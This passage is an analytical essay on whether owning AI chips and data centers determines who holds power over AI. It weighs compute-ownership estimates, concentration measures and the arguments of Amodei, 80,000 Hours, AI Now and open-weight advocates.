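# Does Owning the Chips and Data Centers Decide Who Holds Power over AI?

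## What AI compute is and who owns it today

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips and the data centers that house and power them. A small number of companies own most of it, and even fewer can manufacture the chips. Debates about AI and power often focus on who will build the best model. The question here is whether those with the most chips would still hold the power if everyone had the same model.

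An AI model is a file, and training is the computation that produces it. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the system and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who has them can copy them. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and run (these are called open-weight models), and a thief could copy unpublished weights.

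Every answer or action from a model takes fresh computation, called inference. Two organisations may hold identical weights, but if one has a thousand times as many chips, it can run roughly a thousand times as many copies. Training also takes computation repeatedly, not just once at the start. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference, and in 2024 most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

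Power in this debate can be economic, political or coercive. Economic power is the ability to set prices and terms that others have to accept. Political power is influence over what governments decide and who runs them. Coercive power is the ability to make people comply by force or a credible threat of it, whether through police, armies or cyberattacks. A cloud company may have a great deal of economic power and no coercive power. Power concentration, the outcome that worries people in this debate, means that a small group gains lasting control of any of these kinds of power and others cannot check it. Figures on chip ownership are most directly relevant to economic power, and drawing conclusions from them about political or coercive power takes further argument.

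### From a chip design to a cloud contract

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips for sale, while Google designs its TPU and Amazon its Trainium chiefly for their own data centers. These companies do not manufacture the chips themselves. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the leading AI chips, according to La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*, a newspaper account of Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. TSMC etches the circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into pieces called dies.

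An AI chip's logic die needs high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as stacks of memory chips that sit next to the die and feed its cores with data. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, are key suppliers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that this memory accounts for 63% of an AI chip's component costs, up from 52% at the start of 2024. Packaging then joins the die and memory into one unit, and firms such as Taiwan's ASE Group take part in assembly and testing. Chipmaking has several chokepoints, stages with so few suppliers that one of them, or its government, can refuse the product to others. These chokepoints also limit how fast everyone can build. CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, judges that chip production has become a binding constraint on the AI buildout this year because new factories take years to build.

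Server makers such as Supermicro mount the finished chips in racks, which then go to a data center. One of Nvidia's B300 chips draws up to 1,400 watts, or about 2,260 watts by Epoch AI's count, which includes the chip's share of the server and other computing equipment. Cooling and the rest of the building use additional power. Worldwide, AI compute draws tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to the consumption of New York state. Installation also takes time. In early 2025, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, took about three months after receiving hardware to start earning money from it, but by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks.

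In the last stage, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent chips to outside customers under contract, as do smaller specialists called "neoclouds", of which CoreWeave is by far the largest. Customers pay by the chip-hour (a couple of dollars for an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023 and 2024) or sign contracts lasting years. The four big cloud companies and Meta, which buys chips on a similar scale for its own use, are known as the hyperscalers, the firms with the largest fleets of data centers.

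### Owning, using and denying

A data center's owner and its user can be different companies, as at Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee. In its list of record-setting sites, Epoch AI gives SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is Elon Musk's AI company and is now part of SpaceX. It competes with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

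Microsoft rents some chips from neoclouds and then rents them to its own customers, so one company owns the chips, another leases them and a third uses them. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats it as debatable whether the compute used for this belongs in OpenAI's total, and leaves most of it out, partly because OpenAI may have no operational control over it and could not switch it to research.

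Being able to deny someone compute is different from owning or using it. Epoch AI recounts that in April 2025 the US Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers under the earlier export rules. The department owned none of those chips and had no use for them. TSMC could also withhold chips without running any AI models. Conversely, an owner who has signed a long lease may have no lawful way to take the machines back before it ends, and the outside investors who hold part of Colossus 2 probably have little say over who logs in. Ownership figures therefore identify one group with leverage, but they do not show how much each owner has, and they leave out the suppliers and governments upstream.

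### The ownership estimates

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), which express any chip as a number of Nvidia H100s. Google alone had about 5 million H100e out of some 20 million, or about a quarter, while Meta had about 2.3 million. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to the TPU, a chip Google designed itself and can add to those it buys from Nvidia.

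Nobody publishes a register of chip owners, so Epoch AI has to infer these figures. It starts with the revenue that Nvidia and other vendors report and uses estimated prices to work out how many chips they sold. Working out who bought them is harder. Nvidia tells investors little more than that its largest cloud customers bring in around half of its data center revenue. To divide up that half, Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates (Bloomberg's had Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue and Meta at 9.3%), compares the results with each company's capital spending, and raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3% to 6% because large buyers get discounts. It counts TPUs as Google's and Trainium chips as Amazon's. It has better evidence for CoreWeave and xAI, from company filings and the capacity of known sites. The published numbers are medians from simulations that vary all of these inputs.

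This method has several limits. About a quarter of the compute from Nvidia chips belongs to owners for whom there is no full breakdown, including dozens of neoclouds and the national projects that Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI". The counts include chips that have been sold but not yet switched on, and exclude Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also defines ownership more loosely than legal title. It attributes jointly owned sites to the technology company involved, without strict financial criteria, and advises against reading the figures as a statement of any owner's assets.

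In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by around a million H100e, or 5%. Taking a million H100e out of a total of 21 million raises a 67% share to about 70%. One bookkeeping error can therefore move the hyperscalers' estimated share by three points, when its whole rise since early 2024 is eight. The rise is probably real, given how much the hyperscalers have spent, but its exact size is quite uncertain. It is much more certain that they own well over half of the total.

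The ownership series stops at the end of 2025, although Epoch AI's sales data run well into 2026. Ownership shares could have shifted quickly since then because so much of the stock is new. Epoch finds that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The cumulative stock grew 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, so roughly three fifths of the computing power in mid-2026 came from chips less than a year old. Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026.

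### What the unit leaves out

H100e measures the theoretical computing capacity of a set of chips. It equals a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's, multiplied by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The measure excludes memory, the links between chips, and software quality.

For training, Epoch AI considers this a fair approximation, since arithmetic is usually the limit. Inference often depends more on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an Inference Performance Index, which scores a chip by how many requests it could serve at once for AI agents that work with long documents or histories. By that measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold when measured in 8-bit operations.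 According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips made up half of all peak compute but about 73% of inference capacity, and a single GB300, a Blackwell chip, could do the inference work of eight H200s from the previous generation.

A company that bought mostly Blackwell chips in 2025 therefore has a larger share of the world's inference capacity than its H100e share suggests, and a company with an older fleet has a smaller one. This matters to the opening question because the owner of a copied model would need inference capacity to run it. The new index is also rough. When Epoch tested it on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, the GB300 delivered about half the calculated throughput.

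### Who uses the chips

In September 2026, Epoch published estimates of compute use that can be compared with the estimates of ownership. They cover all the compute that five leading developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of 16 million operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 10.9% |
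| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.8% |

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.13 million H100e. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by then. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were operating if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. The five developers' share is therefore 31% of everything sold, 38% of the operating stock with the shorter lag, and 51% with the longer one. These shares are rough, because the intervals are wide and a sum of medians only approximates the median of the sum. In May, Epoch had judged that the five probably had less than half of the total, which still looks right unless deployment is slow.

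The rest of the world's AI chips were used for other work, such as ranking posts and advertisements, generating video, or running smaller developers' models. Even within Google and Meta, the AI laboratories get only part of the compute. Google owned about 5 million H100e, while Google DeepMind used perhaps 1.6 million; Google says that around half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. OpenAI owned almost no chips but used slightly more compute than DeepMind, on the median estimates. Anthropic also relied on chips it didn't own, on a smaller scale. So at the end of 2025, two of the three largest users of compute among frontier developers rented it.

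OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity grew faster in 2025 than the world's stock of AI compute, which roughly tripled. OpenAI has disclosed capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, which Epoch converts to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100 equivalents. Anthropic's estimated capacity rose from 209,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later. Anthropic's figures are less certain than OpenAI's because the later one rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI described its rival to investors. Anthropic's reported cloud spending, at 42% of OpenAI's, would suggest it had less capacity than the estimate.

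### How concentrated ownership is

Economists often sum up the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. One takes each firm's percentage share, squares it and adds up the squares:

$$HHI = \sum_i s_i^2$$

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

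Epoch's figures give approximate shares for the end of 2025. Google had 5 million of the 20 million H100e, or 25%, and Meta had 2.3 million, or 11.5%. That leaves 34.5 points of the hyperscalers' 71% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The table below divides those points using Epoch's estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales (Microsoft 21%, Amazon about 9% and Oracle 7–8%), applied to the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold. Amazon's figure also includes its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, counted at about 0.66 H100e each. The three results are then scaled up by a fifth so that they add up to 34.5 points.

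| Owner | H100e (millions) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.3 | 16.3% | 264 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.4% | 155 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.2 | 5.8% | 34 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 |

These seven owners contribute about 1,240 points to the index. The remaining 22% of compute adds almost nothing if it belongs to many small owners, and at most 94 points if none of them is bigger than CoreWeave. The index is therefore between about 1,240 and 1,330, roughly what seven or eight equal owners would produce. The division of 34.5% of compute among Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is rough, but it has little effect on the result. The index stays between about 1,180 and 1,590 for any split in which none of the three exceeds Google.

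By the index that antitrust regulators use, ownership of the world's AI compute is concentrated, but below the level that most alarms them. This offers little reassurance, because the index treats all owners as alternatives to one another, and a developer who needs a gigawatt of capacity next year has fewer options. Meta had no cloud division in early 2026, Google and Microsoft need much of their compute themselves, and most neoclouds are too small. Public data do not show how much of the world's stock of chips is available to such a developer.

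### The split between countries

AI compute is distributed far more unevenly between countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Counting each country as a single owner, those two shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of nearly 5,300. The American share may also be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that passes on Epoch's yearly figures, reports that the United States received 60% to 63% of new compute in 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

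The estimate relies on customs records, which are an imperfect source. The Federal Reserve (2026) points out that American imports under the code for graphics processors fall far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would imply, plausibly because chips that arrive inside servers are recorded as something else. Smuggling also makes the records less reliable. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

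Companies also use chips located in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies use about 2.8 million H100e, counting both the chips inside China and those they rent abroad. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute needed to train and serve Chinese models, was nearly the same. The agreement gives the figure some support, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

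Oxford University researchers have counted the world's AI computing hubs by the nationality of their operators. GZERO Media reports that they found American companies operating 87 hubs, around two thirds of the total, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. A hub that Microsoft runs in Europe therefore counts as American. *Globalna AI računalna središta*, an earlier summary of the Oxford work by Mreža, lists only 33 countries with any data center fit for AI training or inference, and 24 with the kind needed for advanced training. American companies designed more than 95% of the accelerators in these data centers.

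Counting data centers can be a very misleading way to compare countries' AI compute, because sites vary so much in size. The Stanford figures in La Nación list 5,427 data centers in the United States, 529 in Germany and 449 in China, but nobody thinks Germany has more AI compute than China. Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, yet each would count as one data center in a national total.

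## The view that compute owners will hold the power

If a handful of companies own most of the world's AI compute, and AI becomes as important as its builders expect, it seems to follow that those companies will hold the power. Several people have argued for versions of this view, for different reasons and sometimes about different companies.

### Amodei's argument

On 15 August 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on social media to Gavin Baker, an investor who had criticised the company's approach to regulation. Amodei called AI "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", and blamed scaling laws rather than regulation. Scaling laws are the regular patterns by which models improve as developers train them with more compute and data. If whoever can spend the most gets the best model, few organisations can afford to compete.

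Amodei thinks open weights only partly remedy the concentration of power over AI. They let anyone have a model without paying to train it, but he thinks they shift the advantage to those with the most compute and chips. A few weeks earlier, in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good and cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". That compute costs very little for someone who asks a model a few questions a day, but it makes up nearly all the cost of running a million copies.

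Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Amodei was talking about economic power and rejected the further claim that the economy would end up with a single company or a handful. Baker had claimed that Amodei once predicted Anthropic might be the only private company left in the world, which Anthropic denies. Amodei's own claim is much weaker and is consistent with a world in which ten firms hold most of the compute.

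Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, summarises Amodei's post as saying that power would go to those with the most computing capacity and chips. The post describes them as "roughly the frontier labs plus maybe hardware providers". This is a strange list if ownership is what matters, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. Amodei seems to mean the companies that use the compute, so he supports only part of the view that its owners will hold the power.

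He has long held the scaling premise. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said he still believed the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" he had in 2017. His interviewer objected that nobody has published a scaling law for reinforcement learning, the training by trial and reward that developers have since added. Outsiders therefore have to take part of the premise on trust. The expense of frontier models is less disputed. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argues for open science and against gatekeepers, but agrees that frontier-scale compute is increasingly scarce and puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions.

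Amodei wrote the July statement because US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. He replied that Anthropic had never asked for one. He was more worried about an authoritarian government building models more powerful than America's, whether or not it published the weights, and about the misuse of capable models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He argued that without American chips, China cannot build more powerful models than the United States can.

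But Amodei also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch, and he thinks it can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones. This is a problem for his argument, because if a developer that is short of chips can stay a few months behind, more compute gives only a short lead in capability, and any lasting advantage has to come mostly from running models rather than training them.

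Anthropic has money at stake in the dispute. It sells access to closed models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed-model companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) notes that Anthropic's shares now trade on the stock market. Amodei answers that the rules he favours exempt smaller companies or slow the leaders. He also counts companies like his own among those who would hold the power, and he is unlikely to do that for publicity. Gupta's *AI power concentrated in too few hands 'almost by accident'* (February 2026) reports an interview in which he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration. His commercial interest is a good reason to check the argument against evidence from people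 who don't have that interest.

### The AI-workforce argument

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, is concerned with political as well as economic power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes how a small number of people could come to make all of the important decisions about the future. Put in terms of compute, the argument has four steps:

1. AI systems can substitute for most human labor.
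2. Compute limits how many copies of an AI worker anyone can run.
3. Whoever controls most of the compute therefore controls most of the labor.
4. Control of labor converts into political power.

80,000 Hours argues at length for the first and last steps. It says less about compute and usually describes the powerful as those with access to the best AI systems, though one of its proposals is to build data centers in democracies outside the United States so that more actors can run AI. The two middle steps explain why people with the same model weights could still be very unequal.

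The first step is a prediction, and nobody knows whether it will come true. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance that it would automate all occupations by 2116. A 69-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions suggests that the researchers' dates deserve little weight. The argument doesn't require full automation, but it does require a lot of automation. If AI did 30% of the world's work and one group controlled half the compute, that group would control about 15% of all labor, which is far more than any employer ever has but still not most of it.

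The second step is empirical too, and much less controversial. Amodei set out his idea of a "country of geniuses in a data center" in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reports that he tied it to the size that computing clusters would reach by about 2027. It is still unclear how much each additional copy is worth. A thousand AI programmers may accomplish little more than a hundred if they all have to wait for the same laboratory result or customer.

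The third step follows only under a further condition. Suppose group $i$ controls compute $C_i$ and its models need an amount $c_i$ to do one unit of work. Its share of all AI labor is

$$\frac{C_i/c_i}{\sum_j C_j/c_j}$$

If everyone runs the same model equally well, every $c$ is the same and cancels out, so a group's share of the AI labor equals its share of the compute. If the models differ, the two shares can differ. A group with 10% of the compute would have 53% of the AI labor if its model needed a tenth as much compute per task as everyone else's. Compute shares therefore matter most when everyone has similar models, which open weights and model theft would bring about. Releasing a model removes its developer's advantage and makes the distribution of chips more important.

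The last step is the most contested, because it is a claim about politics. Large undertakings have always needed many people, who can refuse to take part. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Governments also depend on workers for taxes, and strikes hurt because the strikers' labor is valuable. 80,000 Hours argues that an AI workforce would weaken all these checks. A small group could then use military AI to seize a government, become rich enough to bypass one, or make it harder for other people to see what is going on.

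80,000 Hours calls some of these routes quite speculative and notes that mature democracies almost never suffer coups. Voters, the media and most people who are powerful today would resist losing their influence if they noticed in time. A forum post from August 2026, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, argues that a company or government escapes control only if it passes a self-sustaining level of power before its rivals can recognise the threat and combine against it. Napoleon's France failed when its expansion slowed and its enemies had time to form a coalition. If this is right, a given share of the world's compute is far more dangerous when AI transforms the economy in four years than when it takes ten or more.

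### A version that does not need human-level AI

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, reaches a similar conclusion without the first step. Its report *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) argues that because compute is scarce, the companies that control it can extract rents, meaning income beyond what they could earn if customers had good alternatives. A startup that wants to build models has to get credits from a large technology company or make some other arrangement with one. Otherwise it has to build on another developer's hosted models, which often means depending on the same cloud companies. Vipra and Myers West attribute OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit largely to its need for compute, which also drove Microsoft's $10 billion investment.

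They also argue that owners influence what gets built. They cite what the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the "hardware lottery", in which a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware, whatever its other merits. Very large models suit the hardware that cloud companies have already paid for, so these companies have a reason to keep the field committed to scale. Universities have little chance of changing this, since the largest academic model in the years before the report used 1% of the compute of the largest industry model. Public money doesn't necessarily help, because the original plan for an American national AI research resource would have amounted to one or a few contracts with the big cloud providers.

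This argument does not depend on how capable AI becomes. The AI Now Institute maintains in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the industry's path is harmful "whether or not the technology even works well". Cloud companies can raise prices by adding AI features to software their customers already use, and the institute expects large technology firms to benefit from the data center boom even if AI disappoints. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026) warns that a bust like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. Someone who thinks AI will never replace most workers can reject the AI-workforce argument and still accept this one. Its conclusion is more modest, however, and concerns prices, research agendas and political influence rather than the seizure of governments.

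The evidence for this view is uneven. Vipra and Myers West wrote during an acute chip shortage, and much of what they describe is an incentive to lock customers in rather than a measured effect. They quote Google's claim that 70% of generative-AI startups use its cloud, but advise readers to treat it skeptically, and a startup that uses Google's cloud may also use others. The 2025 report's assertion that AI had no profitable uses yet now looks outdated. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling its shares, the company is profitable and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Profitability doesn't weaken the argument about rents, since a profitable industry has more rent to extract.

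### From owning chips to directing them

Every version of the view depends on the claim that whoever owns compute decides how it is used. This claim is weaker than it looks, because four of the five hyperscalers rent capacity to outside customers, who usually choose what to run on it during the lease.

Colossus, which Anthropic rents from SpaceX, is a good test because the two companies compete. The contract covers more than 220,000 chips and runs until May 2029, according to PitchBook (2026), but either side can end it on 90 days' notice. PitchBook estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or 2% to 4% of the $131 billion that Zvi says the company has on hand. Anthropic could easily afford that, but it could move only if another provider had spare capacity. SpaceX would lose the rent until it found another tenant or a better use for the chips.

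According to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, spreading its compute across several providers gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller developer has. But NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning to investors that the big cloud companies have competing models and might favour them when allocating capacity. Zvi puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, while Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers can leave at any time. If demand falters, the compute owners keep the machines but lose a customer whose payments they were counting on.

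Owning a lot of compute hasn't been enough to win the market for models. In *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* (April 2026), Noahpinion judged that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the business, while Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up despite their large fleets of chips. SpaceX's decision to rent Colossus to Anthropic, a rival, suggests that the chips were worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026), the chip analyst Dylan Patel expects this pattern to spread, because OpenAI and Anthropic earn more from each unit of compute and can outbid everyone else for it. On his forecast, power would still be concentrated, but mainly among the companies that use compute. Owners would have leverage when leases come up for renewal or when there isn't enough capacity for everyone.

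### What would refute the view

The claim about training would fail if a developer with far less compute than the leaders matched them and kept up for a year or two. Using distillation to stay a few months behind wouldn't disprove the claim, since Amodei's argument already allows for that. The claim about running models would fail if running more copies of a model quickly stopped being useful. An organisation with a thousand chips and an open-weight model could then do most of what an organisation with a million chips could do, and the weights would matter more than the hardware.

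A severe compute shortage would test how much control owners have over their tenants. If outside developers kept their capacity, at prices and priority similar to what the owners gave their own AI divisions, owning compute would look more like running a utility than controlling AI developers. That result would not contradict Patel's forecast, because power could still be concentrated among a few large tenants.

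The AI Now Institute's version of this view would be weaker if rental prices for compute fell close to costs and new developers succeeded without special deals with cloud companies. The economist Jason Furman, quoted in Noahpinion, has described the leading edge of AI as "fiercely competitive". If it stays that way and compute owners' margins shrink, the case that they will collect economic rents becomes very weak.

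The AI-workforce argument could withstand all of these findings except the one about additional copies, but its last step could still be wrong. The argument would be seriously weakened if AI did a large share of the world's work and a few companies controlled most of the compute, yet legislatures and courts still taxed those companies, broke them up and enforced orders against them.

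## The view that competition and open models will spread power

People who think competition and open models will spread power mostly accept that a few companies own most of the chips. But they don't think this gives those companies much power as long as the owners have to compete for customers and anyone can download a good model. Under those conditions, an owner that overcharges or turns customers away loses them to another owner, and a developer that does the same loses them to an open-weight model.

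### The open letter of July 2026

The most widely supported statement of this position is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft coordinated it to counter any move in Washington to ban or limit open-weight models. Nvidia's copy (2026) has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and the French developer Mistral. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, which, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), left Anthropic alone in defending the closed business model that all three depend on. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy (2026) listed more than 270 names.

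The letter argues that startups, universities and public bodies can build on advanced open models without paying to train their own. It also argues that competition spreads from models to clouds, chips and applications, lowering prices throughout, and that customers avoid being locked in to a single provider. It warns that a few closed models create a few "single points of failure". But it also asks policymakers to expand startups' and researchers' access to compute, which suggests that open weights alone are not enough.

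Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei agreed with this view on access, competition and customer control, but rejected the claim that open models necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders over attackers.

Many of the signatories have something to gain. Shepard (2026) notes that open models could increase AI adoption around the world, which would help Nvidia sell more chips. Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026) makes the same point about Huang, and adds that Meta had just released a closed model, Muse Spark, citing security. Four of the five hyperscalers signed (Oracle did not), as did CoreWeave and SpaceX. By rough estimates, those six companies owned about 72% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Companies that sell only closed models, such as Anthropic, have the opposite interest.

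These signatures are some evidence for Amodei's claim that open weights shift the advantage towards whoever has the chips, since compute owners would be unlikely to campaign for something that threatened them. The evidence is fairly weak, because signing a letter takes little effort and OpenAI signed although it owns almost no chips.

### Baker, Sacks and LeCun

Gavin Baker, the investor whose podcast remarks prompted Amodei's post, thanked the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas for correcting his story about Anthropic as the world's last private company. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder, Baker then argued more generally that society can respond to a dangerous technology in two ways. It can limit control of AI to a few companies and politicians because wide access is too dangerous, or spread AI as widely as possible because concentrated control is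 too dangerous. Baker thinks history gives little reason to trust a single benevolent power. He has interests of his own, since his firm, Atreides Management, signed the letter and he was an early investor in SpaceX.

The newsletter mtslive objects that something can be too dangerous both to centralise and to distribute, and that the United States treats firearms this way. Amodei also said Baker had posed a false choice, because fair institutions can hold power that would otherwise go to particular people. Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder* reports Douglas's reply that even fully open models leave inequality in place if a few well-funded laboratories hold the compute. Baker's argument doesn't address this, because it is about who may have a model rather than who can run a million copies.

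Douglas also called AI the most competitive market in the world, which supports Baker's view. In the same post, which 瓦砾村夫 (2026) translated into Chinese in *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*, he said that all of the largest companies are trying to offer smarter and cheaper models. Both sides agree that competition is intense today, but they disagree about whether it will last and whether it is enough to spread power.

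David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, answered Amodei in nine posts. Kahn quotes him as saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". Most posts were about regulation. Sacks cited the economist George Stigler's idea of regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains regulation and runs it mainly for its own benefit, and warned that a federal body to approve models would create long queues. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, although a restaurant is much cheaper to open than an AI laboratory.

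According to Shortform's (2026) summary of the podcast, Sacks said that Anthropic can charge a premium only while it stays about six months ahead of open models, and that any technical setback could quickly erode it. If so, even a leading developer has limited power over its customers.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is concerned with what people can read and know. He wants AI to be open, distributed and diverse by default, and argues that societies need AI systems with different values for the same reason they need diverse media. In November 2026 he compared Amodei to the Ottoman rulers who, he said, banned Arabic printing to keep control of dogma, and called this attitude "a new form of medieval obscurantism". NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) notes that the history is more complicated, since Arabic printing took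 place in Aleppo in 1706 and the sultan authorised a press in the capital in 1727.

The weak historical evidence does little to undermine LeCun's argument, which is probably the version of this view that holds up best when compute is unequally distributed. Many newspapers can each use a different model without owning much hardware. To give readers a diversity of answers, each model needs only enough compute to reach its own readers, whereas the AI-workforce argument concerns each group's share of total compute. LeCun could therefore be right about information while Amodei is right about labor.

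### How competition would limit prices

Suppose an hour of a chip's work costs its owner $c$. The owner rents the chip out at a markup $m$, and a developer uses it to run a closed model and adds a markup $d$. The customer pays

$$p = c\,(1+m)(1+d)$$

Open weights reduce $d$, because any company can host the same model and undercut a rival that charges too much. Competition between compute owners reduces $m$, as long as their capacity is interchangeable. A company running an open model on rented Nvidia chips can fairly easily move to another cloud that has them, though moving to Google's TPUs may mean rewriting software. A credible threat to switch may be enough to keep prices down, even if customers rarely do.

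Some evidence about $d$ comes from Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up*. He says that dozens of companies host open models, generally for less than a tenth of the price of frontier models for the same amount of text. Markup can't explain the whole difference, because the open models are often smaller or less capable, and frontier developers also offer service guarantees and legally binding confidentiality. Alderson expects that if the frontier laboratories raised prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of people would switch, especially for less demanding work.

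The difficulty is what happens to $m$ when chips are scarce. Suppose chips cost \$2 an hour to provide and rent for \$4, and developers charge customers \$8 for the work, so both markups are 100%. If 25 million chip-hours are available each day, customers spend \$200 million a day and the developers keep half after paying rent. If everyone then switches to equally good open models but spends the same amount, the hosts bid against one another for the same chip-hours until the rent reaches \$8. Customers pay what they did before, and the developers' markup goes to the compute owners.

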